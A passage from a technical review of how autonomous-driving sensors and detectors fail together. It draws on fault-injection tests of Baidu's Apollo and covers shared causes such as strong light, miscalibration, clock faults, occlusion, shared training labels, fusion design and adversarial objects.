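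In *Testing the Fault-Tolerance of Multi-sensor Fusion Perception in Autonomous Driving Systems*, Tian, Ding and colleagues (2025) measured what happens when one cause affects two sensors. They used Baidu's Apollo software, which fuses camera and lidar data and appears in several experiments above. In a simulator, they added 16 kinds of camera fault and eight kinds of lidar fault to 100 traffic scenarios each. They counted a safety violation, such as a collision or running a red light, only if the car drove the same scenario safely without the fault.

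They also combined faults that have a common cause. With rain and snow on both sensors, Apollo could often compensate because the camera and the lidar lost different parts of the scene. But strong light overexposed the camera and swamped the lidar's receiver at the same time, so the car lost the same part of the scene from both, and violations became considerably more frequent.

The team checked some of these results on a real vehicle, with cardboard boxes in place of other road users. They imitated strong light by pointing a powerful torch at the sensors. On average, 92 per cent of the violations they selected from the simulated strong-light tests happened again on the vehicle. For faults in the camera alone, the figure was about 60 per cent.

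The experiment shows that the same light can disable a camera and a lidar together. A classical detector on that lidar would have no advantage, because it cannot find an obstacle in measurements the sensor never made. These numbers don't measure how often strong light causes trouble in traffic, because the software searched for the most harmful form of each fault. The experiment also recorded how the whole car behaved, rather than what each detector missed.

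### Calibration and timing

A bump in the road can shift several sensors at once. In the tests by Tian and colleagues, tilting the lidar caused an average of 95 violations over 100 scenarios, while tilting the camera caused 0.6. Heat is another shared cause of sensor error. Possenti and colleagues cite studies in which rising temperature disturbed the calibration of car lidars and radars.

A cross-check can detect a misaligned lidar if one of the two channels uses a different sensor. Suppose the lidar has rotated by 1 degree and now places a pedestrian 40 metres ahead about 0.7 metres to one side of her true position. A camera network would still place her correctly, and the software would report a disagreement if its matching rules were strict enough. But if the main network and the classical detector both use that lidar, they would place her in the same wrong position and the software would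 report no disagreement.

Clock errors behave similarly. If only the radar's clock is slow, its detections stop matching the camera's, which causes false alarms but also reveals that something is wrong. If a fault in a shared computer delays both sets of detections by a tenth of a second, they still match. At 20 metres per second, the car is then 2 metres closer to every stationary obstacle ahead than either set shows. To catch this, the software has to check the age of the measurements against a clock that the fault does not affect.

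### Hidden obstacles, labels and assumptions

The classification by Possenti and colleagues covers only the stages before object detection, so it leaves out causes of joint failure that arise even when every sensor works perfectly, the most obvious being occlusion. All of a car's sensors view the scene from nearly the same place, so a parked vehicle that hides a child from one usually hides her from the others.

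Even a sensor mounted on the roof can miss a child behind a parked car. If the far side of a car 1.5 metres high is 20 metres away, a lidar 2.18 metres above the road can see the top of a 1.2-metre-tall child's head over the car only if she is almost 9 metres or more behind it. A child about to step into the road is probably much closer to the car than that. Two detectors with different sensors will then both miss her until she emerges, and the only protection is to drive slowly past places where someone could be hidden.

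Learned detectors can fail together because they share training labels. If the people who labelled the recordings left out fallen ladders, neither a camera network nor a lidar network had any labelled examples to learn from. A classical detector does not learn from labels, which is one of the strongest arguments for using it. But its engineers may still use the same faulty labels to test it and choose its settings. When it correctly detects an unlabelled ladder, the test counts a false detection. If the engineers raise a threshold to remove these detections, the classical detector will miss ladders too.

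Two channels that share no data can still fail together if they share design assumptions. Uber's software in the Tempe crash made no allowance for pedestrians crossing away from a crosswalk, and a company that thought this was unnecessary could have built the same assumption into two channels. If the company's requirements define an obstacle as something at least 30 centimetres high, both teams can meet them and build detectors that ignore a tyre lying flat. Knight and Leveson's students made shared mistakes even though an earlier experiment had removed ambiguities from their specification. An error in the specification would have affected all 27 programs.

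### How fusion can spread a single failure

A car that fuses its sensors' data can fail even when one of the sensors is working. Zhou and colleagues tested five systems that fuse camera and radar data, two that detect objects and three that estimate distances. They disturbed one sensor's data at a time, using three methods for the radar and eight for the camera, including the kind of blurring that dirt on a lens causes.

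Moderately disturbing the camera images made the results much worse, even though the radar data were intact. Disturbing the radar had a smaller effect, particularly on object detection. Zhou and colleagues explain that these systems rely mainly on the camera's detailed data and filter or down-weight the sparse radar points. Apollo, by contrast, depended less on its camera than on its lidar, since it tolerated a tilted camera but not a tilted lidar.

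In both cases, the weaker sensor could not compensate when the dominant one failed. The sensors may have failed quite independently, but the fusion software relied mostly on one of them. A separate radar channel would have kept its own list of obstacles, which the car could compare with the camera's. None of the five systems is a classical detector, and the study did not disturb both sensors at once, so it does not estimate ρ.

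### Objects made to escape detection

Detectors can fail together because of deliberate attacks, as well as chance and bad weather. Tian and colleagues describe earlier work in which researchers altered the shape of three-dimensional objects so that driving software using both a camera and a lidar failed to detect them, which led to crashes. An attacker could place such an object where it would do the most harm. Engineers who measured failure correlation in ordinary traffic would miss this risk, because nobody in that traffic was trying to deceive both networks.

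A classical lidar detector would probably not share this weakness if the altered object is still solid and reasonably tall. The detectability model's guarantee depends on the object's height, its width, and whether it returns the laser beams, and an unusual outline alone does not change these.

An attacker could instead exploit the limits of that guarantee, for example with a surface that returns no beams. Classical radar processing would also hinder the attacker, because it depends on how strongly an object reflects radio waves, not on how it looks to a camera. Both points are inferred from how the detectors work. Tian and colleagues mention no test of such objects against a classical detector, and a carmaker would need one before relying on the difference.
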